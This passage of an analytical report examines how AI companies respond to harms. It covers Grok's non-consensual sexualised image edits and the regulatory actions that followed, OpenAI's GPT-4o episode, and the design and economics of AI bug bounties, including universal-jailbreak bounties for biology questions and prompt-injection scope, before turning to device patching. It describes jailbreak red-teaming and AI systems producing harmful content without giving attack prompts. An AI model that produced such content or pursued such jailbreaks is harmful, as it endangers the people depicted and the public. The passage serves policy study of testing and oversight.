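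xAI may have run such tests privately. If so, they either missed a failure that ordinary users found within days or found it and didn't prevent the launch. No clever attack was necessary, because people could simply ask. The episode supports Microsoft's preference for starting with the damage a product could do. A tester who began with a button for editing strangers' photographs would probably have thought of undressing them within minutes.

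Claude produces only text, but Anthropic tests whether it will help build or run systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. Mythos 5.1 gave some technical help in a small number of cases. Anthropic found that adding its production safeguards made this less common.

### xAI's changes and the regulators

On January 9, 2026, X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify and probably reduced the number of images. It also meant that people had to pay xAI to use the feature. The British prime minister's office called the change insulting to victims. People could still make images for free in Grok's separate app.

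Five days later, X announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, for all users, including subscribers. It also said it would block users from creating such images where they were illegal. When Reuters journalists tested Grok in mid-January with photographs of themselves and colleagues, it still produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, even though they had told it that the people shown didn't consent. In a second round near the end of the month, it did so for 29 of 43, which was an improvement but still a poor result for a problem the company had said it was fixing.

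Governments reacted quickly during the first two months of the year:

| Place | Action |
|---|---|
| Indonesia and Malaysia | Blocked Grok temporarily on January 10 and 11 |
| Britain | The media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation of X on January 12, and the data protection regulator followed on February 3 |
| California | The attorney general opened an investigation on January 14 and ordered xAI to stop two days later |
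| European Union | The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents about Grok on January 8 and opened a formal investigation on January 26 |
| France | Prosecutors searched X's Paris office on February 3 as part of a wider criminal investigation |
| Ireland | The data protection regulator opened an investigation on February 17 |

The Commission's investigation is the most relevant to testing because it covers whether X assessed the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in Europe. EU law requires this for changes with a critical effect on a large platform's risks, so X could break the law by failing to look for a danger in advance, regardless of how it dealt with the images later. The possible fines are substantial, at up to 6% of worldwide turnover under EU law and 10% of worldwide revenue under British law.

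Some of the people depicted also went to court. Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, sued xAI in January over sexualised images of her. xAI sued her in return, arguing that as an account holder she was bound by its terms of service, which required her to bring the case in Texas.

### What moved each company

The order of events gives some clues about which pressures worked.

| Date | Change | What came shortly before |
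|---|---|---|
| April 28, 2025 | OpenAI starts withdrawing the GPT-4o update | Complaints from users |
| August 2025 | OpenAI brings GPT-4o back for paying users | Complaints from users |
| September 29, 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | The Raine lawsuit and heavy press coverage |
| January 9, 2026 | X limits Grok's images to subscribers | Press coverage, the EU's order and British threats of action |
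| January 14, 2026 | X restricts edits of real people | Blocks in two countries and Ofcom's investigation |

Users had the fastest effect on OpenAI, but they didn't always push it towards safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many people complained that they had lost a warmer companion, and the company restored the old model within days. Two weeks later, the Raines blamed that model for their son's death. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. A company that listens closely to its customers can therefore make a harmful product more harmful, particularly if some customers have become attached to it.

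Lawsuits probably sped up work that OpenAI had already begun. They also kept attention on the subject after newspapers stopped covering it, which matters because adding a test once is easier than maintaining it for every new model. Regulators played a smaller but visible part. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies, including OpenAI and xAI, about how their companion chatbots affect children.

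With xAI, regulators and national governments seem to have mattered most. Complaints from the women in the pictures circulated for more than a week before the first restriction, and Musk at first responded to some of the edited images with laughing emojis. xAI answered journalists' questions with the automatic message "Legacy Media Lies". The company changed course once countries began blocking Grok and investigators became involved, although press coverage had helped to bring them in.

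Advertisers had little visible influence in either case. ChatGPT carried no advertising in 2025, and many large advertisers had already left X in the two years after Musk bought it, so advertisers had less business to withdraw from X.

### Could the companies have foreseen this?

In its answer to the Raine lawsuit, OpenAI attributed the harm partly to Adam Raine's misuse of ChatGPT, including what it called "unforeseeable use". A company deciding what to test has to foresee only the kind of harm, even if nobody could have predicted Raine's particular conversations. OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm, since its tests included a self-harm category and the GPT-4o system card included a warning about emotional reliance. The Garcia lawsuit over a teenager's death had also made headlines six months before Raine died.

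OpenAI has a stronger case on two narrower points. It said in its May 2025 account that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and such a rapid change is easy to underestimate. The short tests then in use may also have made it hard to see that safeguards weakened over very long conversations. Neither point explains why OpenAI ignored its testers' doubts about the April update, and the second is an argument that it should have run longer tests.

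Foreseeability is also separate from causation, which OpenAI's defence centres on. A court could find that the company should have anticipated the danger but that ChatGPT didn't cause a particular death. Foreseeability is the useful question for someone choosing what to test, because they are choosing before any particular death has happened.

xAI has almost no such excuse. In May 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that people were asking Grok to remove women's clothes in replies on X, and that it was producing pictures of them in bikinis or lingerie. In August, a journalist at The Verge found that Grok's new video tool made topless clips of Taylor Swift without her having asked for nudity. And xAI's own acceptable use policy already prohibited showing real people in a pornographic manner. The company had written down the harm, seen public reports of it and then released a button that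 made it easier.

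## Bug bounties and the prices companies pay outsiders

Outside journalists exposed Grok's failures. Companies can also pay outsiders to look for flaws by offering bug bounties, whose terms show which failures qualify and how much the company will pay for them. OpenAI's highest reward is about $172,000, for a flaw in its ordinary software. None of the main bounties at the large AI companies lists a reward for reporting a chatbot that gradually talks a distressed user out of calling a helpline.

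### From report to payment

A bounty starts with a scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw that qualify. Outside researchers, often called hunters, report flaws within that scope, usually through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Someone at the company then has to triage each report, which means reproducing the flaw, checking whether anyone has reported it before and judging how severe it is. The price depends mainly on severity, and usually only the first person to report a flaw is paid.

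In July, GitHub (2026), the code-hosting service that Microsoft owns, published an unusually simple price list:

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The first-reporter rule puts much of the risk on hunters. If five people find the same critical flaw in the public programme and each is equally likely to report it first, the flaw is worth an average of $2,000 to each. The company pays once but has to read five reports. The duplicates are still informative, because criminals can probably find a flaw that five hunters found independently.

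The cost of triage explains some rules that look stingy. Anthropic's security bounty doesn't pay for reports that are too vague to reproduce. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a separate bounty for safety problems, which covers prompt injection only if the attack works at least half the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rightly objects that much less reliable attacks can also do serious damage. An injection that works 40% of the time would be very dangerous but would not qualify for payment.

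Unreliable attacks take more work to check. A reviewer who tries an attack five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work at least once if it succeeds half the time, but only a 23% chance if it succeeds one time in 20. OpenAI could lower its reliability threshold and require hunters to submit records of many attempts, which would shift most of the work to the hunters.

### Scope as a choice about effort

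OpenAI runs three bounties. It raised the top reward in its security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 (SecurityWeek, *OpenAI Offering $100K Bounties for Critical Vulnerabilities*). In November 2026 it added bonuses and raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than fourfold on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The safety bounty pays up to $7,500, according to SecurityWeek. The third is a private bounty for biology jailbreaks, and OpenAI doubled its reward to $50,000 in July (OpenAI, 2026).

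| Programme | Highest price | What qualifies | Jailbreaks | Other harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security | $30,000 for most critical flaws, $100,000 for exceptional ones, $172,000 with bonuses | Software flaws in products such as ChatGPT, Codex and the API | Excluded | Only through a security flaw |
| OpenAI, safety | $7,500 | Hijacked agents, leaked company secrets, ways around account bans | Excluded | Case by case |
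| OpenAI, biology | $50,000 | A universal jailbreak on a fixed biology challenge | Required | Not covered |
| Anthropic, biology | $35,000 | A universal jailbreak on fixed biology questions | Required | Not covered |
| Google, AI products | $20,000 before bonuses | Harmful actions by agents, data leaks, phishing, model theft | Excluded | Only through an attack |
| Microsoft, Copilot | $30,000 | Manipulated answers and data leaks that affect someone else | Mostly excluded | Only through an attack |

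*Anthropic's and Google's terms are from spring 2026, and Microsoft's are from 2025.*

In the allocation model, an hour spent on an out-of-scope surface earns nothing. No programme in the table pays for finding a reliable way to get a model's help with stalking or propaganda, though surveillance and covert influence made up nearly half of the misuse cases counted earlier. OpenAI's safety bounty does pay for answers that reveal proprietary information about its models' reasoning, and Google pays for attacks that steal a model's parameters, but those losses fall largely on the companies themselves.

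Self-interest only partly explains the biology bounties, and how easily a reviewer can judge a submission probably matters too. A reviewer can check a jailbreak against a fixed list of questions or confirm that an agent leaked a file. OpenAI will consider reports of other harm to users if they show a direct path to the harm and suggest specific fixes. A report about a faulty account check can meet those conditions much more easily than one about a model's habit of agreeing with people.

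Google defends its exclusion of jailbreaks on similar grounds. It argues that fixing harmful content takes long-term work on patterns across many reports, so it asks people to use the feedback tools inside its products. This is a fair argument against paying for every bad answer, since a patient user can produce an almost unlimited number of them, but a weaker one against paying people who identify the patterns.

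In 2021, Twitter ran a small bounty contest for finding bias in the software that cropped its users' photographs. The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student who showed that the software favoured faces that looked younger, slimmer and lighter-skinned. Another entry won a prize for showing that the software favoured English text over Arabic. The contest lasted only about a week, but it gave Twitter evidence of biases that a search for software flaws would have missed.

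Neither OpenAI's safety bounty nor its biology bounty excludes attacks in languages other than English. A bounty hunter could try isiZulu, but would earn no extra money for it and might have to persuade a reviewer who can't read the result.

Companies also disagree about who is responsible for the same kind of attack. OpenAI may pay for a prompt injection, while GitHub holds users responsible for injections hidden in material they chose to give an AI tool. GitHub's position makes some sense when a person downloads and runs a stranger's program, but less for coding agents, because people use them partly to examine code they don't yet trust.

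### The biology jailbreak bounties

For more than two years, Anthropic has paid outsiders to attack its biology safeguards. In August 2024, it offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. About 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking a prototype and found none that met Anthropic's criteria. But the prototype refused far too many harmless questions, so the result mainly showed that a very cautious system is hard to break.

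A more usable version didn't hold up as well. In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 researchers had more than 300,000 chats with it, and four teams shared $55,000, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic estimated that participants worked 3,700 hours in all, so the prizes averaged about $15 an hour, though nearly all participants earned nothing. Few consultants would accept those terms, but some participants presumably enjoyed the puzzle or wanted the reputation.

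In May 2025, Anthropic raised its offer to $25,000 for a test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that lasted about a week. By spring 2026 it was offering $35,000.

OpenAI has changed both the price and the task:

| Model | Reward for a universal jailbreak | Task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | $25,000 | Ten biology and chemistry questions |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | $25,000 | Five biology questions, in the Codex desktop app only |
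| GPT-5.6 onwards, July 2026 | $50,000 | A fixed biology challenge |

For GPT-5, OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions with several different jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) asked for a single prompt that would work from a clean chat without triggering the moderation system, and only the first person to find one would get the full $25,000. Under that rule, the second-best team could do nearly as much work but would get a smaller award only if OpenAI chose to give one.

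The five-question test is clear, but it poorly imitates what the persistent novice in OpenAI's threat model would do. A jailbreak that gets a model to answer five questions might fail over three weeks of troubleshooting, and a slow method that requires many conversations couldn't win the prize. Limiting the GPT-5.5 bounty to one app also gave hunters no reason to check whether the API was easier to attack, although Varian's weakest-link model suggests they should have had a reason to.

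The bounties for biology are private. OpenAI and Anthropic select applicants with relevant experience and require them to sign nondisclosure agreements. This keeps dangerous prompts and answers from spreading, but the agreement for GPT-5.5 also covered findings and communications, so participants couldn't independently describe even the general kind of failure they found. A company could protect the details and still publish the number of participants, their total hours, the languages they used and the number of partial wins.

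Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic reported over 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak. Value The Markets' *Anthropic Addresses Jailbreak Claims Against Claude Fable 5 AI Model* adds that the company also tried more than 30 known techniques. Suppose hunters would take T hours on average to find a universal jailbreak, with the same chance of success in every hour. The probability of finding none in 1,000 hours is then exp(−1,000/T), which is only 5% if T is 334. The result is therefore decent evidence that these hunters would need more than 334 hours on average. It is much weaker evidence about a public launch, when 10,000 people might each spend an hour trying in the first week.

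The technique that led to export controls that June wasn't what the bounty had asked for. Anthropic responded with a new HackerOne programme in which Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 for review. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for severity. Quartz (2026) lists the four criteria:

- how much capability the jailbreak unlocks
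- how many kinds of task it works for
- how easily someone could turn it into a weapon
- how easily other people could discover it

A scale like this would let a company pay for narrow but dangerous jailbreaks, which an all-or-nothing prize for universal ones mostly misses.

### Bounties compared with salaries

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013), the best-known comparison between bounties and staff, examined about three years of rewards for Google's Chrome and Mozilla's Firefox web browsers. Each programme cost a little under $200,000 a year, roughly as much as employing one browser security developer by the study's estimate, and turned up far more flaws than one person was likely to find.

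| Browser | Total paid | Rewards | Average reward | Share of publicly reported, repaired flaws found through the bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | $580,000 | 501 | About $1,160 | 28% |
| Firefox | $570,000 | 190 | $3,000 | 24% |

Google's rewards for Chrome flaws varied widely, while Mozilla paid a fixed amount for Firefox flaws. This helped Google buy more than two and a half times as many flaws for about the same money. The large rewards may have attracted people who usually earned small ones. The browsers also differed in their code and in how many flaws they contained, so pricing probably wasn't the only reason for the gap.

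The comparison makes bounties look better than they are because it leaves out the staff who read reports and repair the flaws. Hunters also choose what to examine, whereas a manager can tell an employee to spend a month on an unpopular component. Bounties were a cheap supplement to security teams but could not replace them, since about three-quarters of the repaired flaws came from other sources.

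OpenAI's security bounty has also cost it little. In spring 2026, Quinn reported for the technology site DIGIT that OpenAI had rewarded 417 flaws and that payments over the previous three months averaged $590.95. At that average, all 417 rewards would have totaled about $246,000 over nearly three years. The advertised maximum was already $100,000, about 170 times the recent average.

The safety bounty's average was $500 at that point. The later Effective Altruism Forum post found a three-month average of $250, the minimum payment, and counted only six rewarded flaws in all. The post suggests that the most likely explanation is robust products, but that too few people may know about the bounty or OpenAI may interpret its rules narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish the reports it accepts and rejects.

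### How hunters choose a programme

A bug bounty hunter has to weigh each reward against the chance of earning it and the time it will take. Suppose one programme offers $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, and a hunter thinks she has a 2% chance of finding one in 100 hours. Another programme pays $2,000 for a medium-severity software flaw. She thinks she has a 60% chance of finding one in 20 hours, with a 30% chance that somebody has already reported it.

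| Programme | Expected reward | Hours | Expected reward per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 0.02 × $50,000 = $1,000 | 100 | $10 |
| Software flaw | 0.6 × 0.7 × $2,000 = $840 | 20 | $42 |

The jailbreak prize would have to rise to $210,000 to match the smaller prize. A bounty hunter who relies on the income would demand even more, because she would have a 98% chance of working two and a half weeks for nothing.

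The software programme will become less attractive over time. If each further search takes twice as long and the chances of success stay the same, her expected earnings fall to $21 an hour for the second flaw and $10.50 for the third. By then, a newly opened programme that still has easy flaws looks much better.

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) studied 35 public programmes on HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* They found that a hunter's chance of finding another flaw in the same programme fell so quickly that higher rewards could hardly make up for it. Hunters therefore had a strong incentive to move to new programmes. For AI companies, this means that older products will tend to lose hunters even if many people still use them. OpenAI's bonus pools for recently launched features strengthen that tendency, though they also bring in testers when a feature has had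 the least scrutiny. After July 27, 2026, OpenAI's biology bounty also excluded jailbreaks that worked only on GPT-5.5.

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for Good*, also used HackerOne data and found less competition between programmes. New programmes had little effect on the number of valid reports that existing ones received, perhaps because the number of hunters was growing too. Programmes received fewer valid reports as they aged, but widening their scope could offset the decline.

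The study estimated a price elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, using a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the reward from other differences between companies. Doubling the reward would therefore bring in only about 7 to 15% more valid reports. Many hunters apparently care more about learning, reputation or the challenge than about a larger payment.

If the same elasticity applied to OpenAI, quadrupling its rewards would produce about 15 to 32% more valid reports. At an elasticity of 0.15, OpenAI would receive 23% more reports and spend nearly five times as much in total. Each additional report would cost about 17 times the old price.

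That measure counts a minor flaw and a catastrophic one as equal, so the deal may be better than it looks. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) studied what happened after Google raised its rewards in July 2024, by up to 200% for flaws with the greatest impact. Google received more high-value reports, some from experienced hunters who shifted their attention and others from skilled researchers new to the programme. The change wasn't a randomised experiment, so something else could have contributed, but the finding fits well with Sridhar and Ng's. Raising every reward may bring in few extra reports overall, while raising the reward for one kind of flaw can change where good hunters look.

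This is encouraging for neglected surfaces such as low-resource languages and long conversations. A company might get serious work on them without spending much more in total, by shifting part of an existing budget and defining a result that reviewers can check.

### What exploit brokers pay

Hunters can also sell to brokers, which buy ways of breaking into devices and usually resell them to governments. These buyers want flaws that the manufacturer doesn't know about, so a sale leaves the public exposed. Crowdfense, a broker based in the United Arab Emirates, published these prices in April 2024:

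| Target | Crowdfense's price |
|---|---|
| iPhone | $5 million to $7 million |
| Android phones | Up to $5 million |
| WhatsApp or iMessage | $3 million to $5 million |
| Safari | Up to $3.5 million |
| Chrome | Up to $3 million |

Manufacturers usually offer less than brokers. Apple raised its highest reward to $2 million in October 2025, and bonuses can bring the total above $5 million. Google's top reward for Chrome was $250,000 in August 2024, a twelfth of Crowdfense's maximum. The comparison exaggerates the difference because brokers generally want a complete, reliable attack, often made from several flaws, while a bounty may pay for one flaw and a demonstration. Brokers may also pay in instalments and stop if the manufacturer fixes the flaw. Many bounty hunters wouldn't sell to a broker at any price.

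No major broker seems to advertise a comparable price for a jailbreak. A buyer has less reason to pay millions for one, because the developer can change its classifiers for everyone at once, whereas a phone remains vulnerable until its owner installs an update. Anyone using the jailbreak must also send forbidden requests to a company that may be watching for them.

But a buyer's price is a poor measure of the harm a jailbreak can do. Suppose a jailbreak raises the chance of the $10 trillion engineered pandemic in the earlier example by one in a million over a year. Closing it for that year would be worth $10 million to society, 200 times OpenAI's current reward of $50,000. OpenAI doesn't have to pay that much, because a bounty only needs to attract enough skilled people and cover their effort and risk. The low expected wage in the invented example is a better reason to think the reward may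 be too small.

### The flood of AI-written reports

AI has made it very easy to write a plausible report about a flaw that doesn't exist. Someone can ask a chatbot to examine a program, then paste its answer into a form to seek a reward. If a report takes two minutes and has a 1% chance of earning $500, its expected value is $5, or $150 for an hour of work. Disproving that one report may take someone else an hour.

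The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, decided to end their bug bounty after the share of reports that proved genuine fell from above 15% in earlier years to below 5% in 2025. Lead developer Daniel Stenberg announced the decision in January 2026 in *The End of the curl Bug-Bounty*. Since 2019 the bounty had paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, or about $1,150 each.

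If 15% of reports describe real flaws, a reviewer reads about seven to find one, and at 5% the reviewer reads 20. If each review takes an hour and the reviewer's time is worth $100, the cost of finding one real flaw rises from about $670 to $2,000. That is more than curl's average reward, and volunteers do much of the work on an open-source project. Stenberg hoped that ending the rewards would remove the reason to send worthless reports. Sridhar and Ng's low elasticity estimate suggests that many serious researchers would keep reporting flaws anyway, though it covers changes in the size of a reward, not its removal.

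By April, Stenberg was saying that worthless reports had become less common, but that AI was helping people find so many real flaws that the maintainers still had too much to do. Ending a bounty may discourage people who are guessing, but it doesn't reduce the time needed to understand and repair a real flaw.

GitHub kept its bug bounty but changed the terms after a sharp rise in reports without a working demonstration, some of them long theoretical accounts produced by AI. It still welcomes AI-assisted research if a person has checked the result. It now sends branded merchandise instead of cash for reports that lead to a small improvement but show no significant security impact.

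GitHub's July price list cut public rewards by at least half at every severity level and lowered the reward for a critical flaw from between $20,000 and $30,000 or more to a flat $10,000, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). Hunters can qualify for higher, invitation-only rates with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. Seven low-severity findings would earn only $1,750 at public prices, but because they qualify a hunter for the higher rates, hunters still have some reason to look for minor flaws.

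OpenAI raised its rewards while GitHub was cutting its public ones, but both now favour bug hunters with a good record. OpenAI offers a multiplier for high-quality reports and a five-tier loyalty scheme. It also uses its own models to find and reproduce flaws and to test repairs, and has brought in the security firm Cathedral to attack its systems with those models. If AI finds most of the easy flaws first, hunters will be left with the difficult ones and will need more money to look for them. That would be a good reason to raise rewards, though OpenAI hasn't given it.

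Hunters also have access to strong AI tools, which changes the earlier calculation. Suppose AI cuts the hypothetical hunter's search from 20 hours to two, and the chance of a duplicate rises from 30% to 90% because everyone else has the same tools. Her expected reward falls from $840 to $120, but she now earns $60 an hour instead of $42. She has good reason to send more reports, all of which the company has to check, even though nine out of ten of her genuine findings will be duplicates.

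One solution is to make whoever runs the AI check its findings before reporting them. Anthropic (2026) uses Claude to look for flaws in open-source software, and outside security firms review the findings before notifying the maintainers. An individual bounty hunter usually can't afford outside review, so bounty programmes rely on report limits and hunters' reputations. GitHub lets newcomers without a sufficient record submit up to four reports while they establish one.

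A limit of four reports should be enough for a professional who has found a real software flaw. It could matter more if AI companies applied the same limit to reports of harm to users, where the person with the most useful knowledge may have no track record in security. For example, a Telugu-speaking nurse might notice dangerous medical advice in Telugu that an experienced bug hunter couldn't read. She would have trouble getting into the private biology bounties, and most public bounties wouldn't pay for her finding.

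## Slow patching of neglected devices and platforms

Paying someone to find a security flaw protects people only once the fix reaches them. In ordinary computing that often takes weeks, and some devices never get the fix. Security firms and governments record attacks on computers far more thoroughly than anyone records attacks on AI models, so phones and routers offer a way to check whether attackers target the systems defenders have spent least on protecting. Sometimes they do, but many poorly defended systems go years without being attacked.

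### How an Android fix reaches a phone

A patch is an update that repairs a flaw. Apple makes both the iPhone and its software, so it can send a patch to every supported phone on the same day. On Android, a patch usually takes a longer route:

1. Google repairs the shared Android code and gives phone makers advance notice.
2. Chip makers repair the software that runs their own parts, such as the graphics processor.
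3. Each phone maker adapts the repairs to its own version of Android and tests them on its models.
4. Some mobile carriers run further tests before they let the update out.
5. The owner installs it and restarts the phone.

Kailani Jones and colleagues measured part of this route in *Deploying Android Security Updates* (2020), using data from the four largest American carriers. For phones that still had support, manufacturers and carriers took a median of 24 days to release a security update, and the phones took a median of 11 more days to install it.

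A chip maker's fix can take months to reach phones. In the summer of 2022, Google's Project Zero team reported five flaws in graphics processors designed by Arm, which fixed them by August. In late November, all the phones with these processors that the team tested were still vulnerable, including Google's own Pixel.

Since 2025, Google has held most Android fixes for larger quarterly releases, unless a flaw is especially risky. Its July 2025 bulletin listed no fixes, and September's listed more than 100. This schedule gives phone makers less work each month, but more people know about each flaw, and for longer, before the fix comes out.

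Many phones run versions of Android that Google no longer patches. According to Google's figures from December 2025, about 42% of Android devices ran version 12 or older, and Google had stopped patching version 12 that spring. With around three billion Android devices in use, that is more than a billion. Google can still partly protect them by scanning for harmful apps and updating some components through its app store.

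Good measurements of the whole Android population are scarce. In 2015, Daniel Thomas and two Cambridge colleagues estimated that, on average, 88% of Android devices were exposed to at least one of 11 critical flaws. Thomas later admitted in *Measuring security and cybercrime* that he mostly had no newer numbers.

### A botnet of cheap television boxes

In March 2025, the security company HUMAN described BadBox 2.0, a botnet (a group of hijacked devices under common control) of more than a million cheap television boxes, tablets and projectors. The devices ran the open-source version of Android without Google's certification, so they lacked Google's built-in scanning for harmful apps. Some left the factory with a backdoor, and others got one through unofficial app stores. When Google sued the operators that July, it put the number of devices above ten million.

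The operators made money by faking ad clicks and renting out the owners' home internet connections, which let other criminals hide where their traffic came from. An owner might notice only a slow connection. Most of the harm fell on advertisers and people attacked through the box, so neither the buyer nor the maker had much reason to pay for security.

BadBox is weaker evidence about slow patching than it first appears, because a faster patch would not have helped a buyer whose box left the factory with malware on it. It is an example of a broader kind of neglect, in which nobody with a reputation to protect is responsible for the device after the sale.

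### Routers and firewalls at the edge of the network

Edge devices are the routers, firewalls and similar equipment that connect an organisation's network to the internet. They include gateways for virtual private networks (VPNs), which let staff log in from outside. A device reaches end of support when its manufacturer stops looking for flaws and issuing patches.

The *2026 DBIR*, an annual study of data breaches by the telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025. It tracks how organisations handle the flaws listed in the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) catalogue of known exploited flaws.

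| Measure | Previous year | Latest year |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches that began with a software flaw | 20% | 31% |
| Breaches that involved network devices, where investigators knew what the attackers hit | 1.5% | 5% |
| Catalogued flaws that organisations had fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

Verizon also changed how it classifies remote-access equipment, so comparing its new figure directly with the 0.3% its previous edition gave for network devices would misleadingly suggest a rise of about 17-fold. Even the best-run organisations struggle with the volume of patches. In every year Verizon studied, 60 to 70% of the catalogued flaws were still open a week after detection.

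SecurityWeek's *Verizon DBIR Flags Major Patch Delays on VPNs, Edge Appliances* reported that, in the 2025 edition, edge devices and VPNs had grown from 3% to 22% of the targets when attackers exploited flaws. Some websites wrongly credit this figure to the 2026 edition. Organisations had fully fixed 54% of the edge flaws, compared with 38% of those in CISA's whole catalogue. The two samples differ, but organisations may well have been patching edge devices better than most other things. Attackers still targeted these devices, presumably because breaching one firewall can give them access to a whole network.

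*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed. Security and networking products accounted for 21 of them, and 14 affected edge devices. The true number for edge devices is probably higher, because most of them can't run the monitoring software that catches intruders on a laptop.

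The same data are good evidence against explaining zero-days by neglect alone. The largest technology companies spend heavily on security, yet they had the most zero-days. Operating systems accounted for 39 of the 90. Browsers fell below 10%, which Charrier and colleagues take as a sign that years of hardening have worked, though attackers may also have become better at hiding. Slow patching can't explain any zero-day, since no patch was available to install.

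None of these figures is specific to devices past their support date. The closest comes from a Verizon scan that found between 45,000 and 50,000 unsupported cellular modems with their management page open to the internet. Mining companies and utilities use such modems to reach remote equipment, and attackers use them as relays to hide attacks on others. A company whose modem relays an attack may suffer no loss itself, which makes this an example of the external harm in the allocation model.

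### CISA's 2026 order

In February 2026, CISA's *Reducing the Attack Surface for End-of-Support Edge Devices* (2026), a fact sheet written with the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned that state-backed attackers were using unsupported devices to enter networks and stay there. It gives no count of the attacks. CISA also issued an order, BOD 26-02, to American civilian agencies. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA shifts federal cyber security landscape with sweeping mandate* lists these steps:

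| Deadline | What agencies must do |
|---|---|
| At once | Move to a supported software version if one exists, unless that would disrupt critical work |
| May 2026 | Report every device they have that is on CISA's list |
| February 2027 | Remove listed devices whose support has ended by then |
| August 2027 | Remove all the unsupported edge devices they have identified |
| February 2028 | Have a lasting process that finds and removes devices before support ends |

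Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices* describes the February 2027 step more narrowly, as covering only devices already past support. On either reading, an agency can lawfully keep some known weak points for a year or more. CISA can move faster when an attack is under way. Its emergency directive *ED 25-03 Identify and Mitigate Potential Compromise of Cisco Devices* (2025) told agencies to disconnect unsupported Cisco firewalls.

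The order does not cover military systems, industrial control equipment, or cloud services from the government's marketplace of vetted providers. Private companies get only advice. Agencies pay for the replacements, and the manufacturers that chose when to end support will sell many of the new devices. The order gives agencies a strong reason to replace old firewalls but gives manufacturers little new reason to support them for longer.

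### Why a small platform can be neglected and safe

For years, Macs had little antivirus software and little malware. O'Donnell (2008) used game theory to estimate when malware writers would switch to attacking Macs. He assumed that antivirus software stopped 80% of attacks on Windows and that Mac users had none. Under those assumptions, malware writers would switch once Macs made up about 16% of the world's computers, according to a summary by Engadget (2011).

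A simple version of the calculation gives almost the same answer. If Macs are a share f of all computers and Windows antivirus stops 80% of attacks, an attack on Windows succeeds on 0.2(1 − f) of all computers and an attack on Macs succeeds on f. The two are equal when f is 0.2/1.2, or about 17%. If Windows antivirus improved to 95%, the threshold would drop to about 5%. A small platform can therefore become a target just because the big one got safer.

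This calculation leaves out the cost of switching to Macs. In Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, a security researcher explained that criminals could buy ready-made Windows malware, while anyone attacking Macs had to build their own tools. That added cost should push the real threshold above 16%.

In 2012 the Flashback malware infected more than 650,000 Macs, according to The Conversation's *Think your Macs beyond malware attack*, even though Macs were still well under 16% of the world's computers. Flashback used a flaw in Java, which ran on both Windows and Macs. Oracle had patched Java for Windows in February, but Apple, which distributed its own version, didn't release a patch until April. Criminals were already using the flaw against Windows, so much of the work needed to switch to Macs was already done.

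Mac malware may also have been more common than it looked, because few Mac users ran software that could have reported an infection. USENIX's *Musings* describes a large collection of attack data from the antivirus maker Symantec that contained very little about Macs.

### Why attackers leave many weak targets alone

Most internet users take poor precautions, yet most get through the year unharmed. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by pointing out that a mass attack has to be profitable on average. Suppose a thief tries to get into bank accounts using the names of people's dogs as passwords. If finding each name costs $1, and one person in 1,000 has an account that it opens, worth $300, then trying a million people costs $1 million and brings in $300,000.

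The weakest-link model from the start of this reference needs an important correction. Varian's besiegers can see where the wall is low, while a mass attacker has to spend resources to find out. Florêncio and Herley argue that such an attacker faces everyone's combined effort. Careful users lower the attacker's average return, which protects careless users too.

An attacker who puts effort into each victim needs a way to identify the valuable ones. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that this works only if value is visible and concentrated in a few people. An old firewall at a government ministry meets both conditions, because its owner is obviously worth attacking and a program can scan the internet for its login page at almost no cost.

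### Old exploits keep working

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) examines why mass attackers use so few of the flaws available to them. Building a reliable exploit takes a lot of work and running it takes little, so an attacker with one that works has little reason to build another. A second exploit for the same version of the same program adds almost nothing because it reaches the same machines. The attacker switches to a new exploit when patching has reduced the number of vulnerable machines.

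In their model, the number of vulnerable machines after time t is

N(t) = N θ exp(−λt),

where N is the number of machines, θ is the fraction with the flaw and λ is the rate of patching. They cite research in which patching 90% of systems could take more than six months. At exactly six months, λ is about 0.38 a month.

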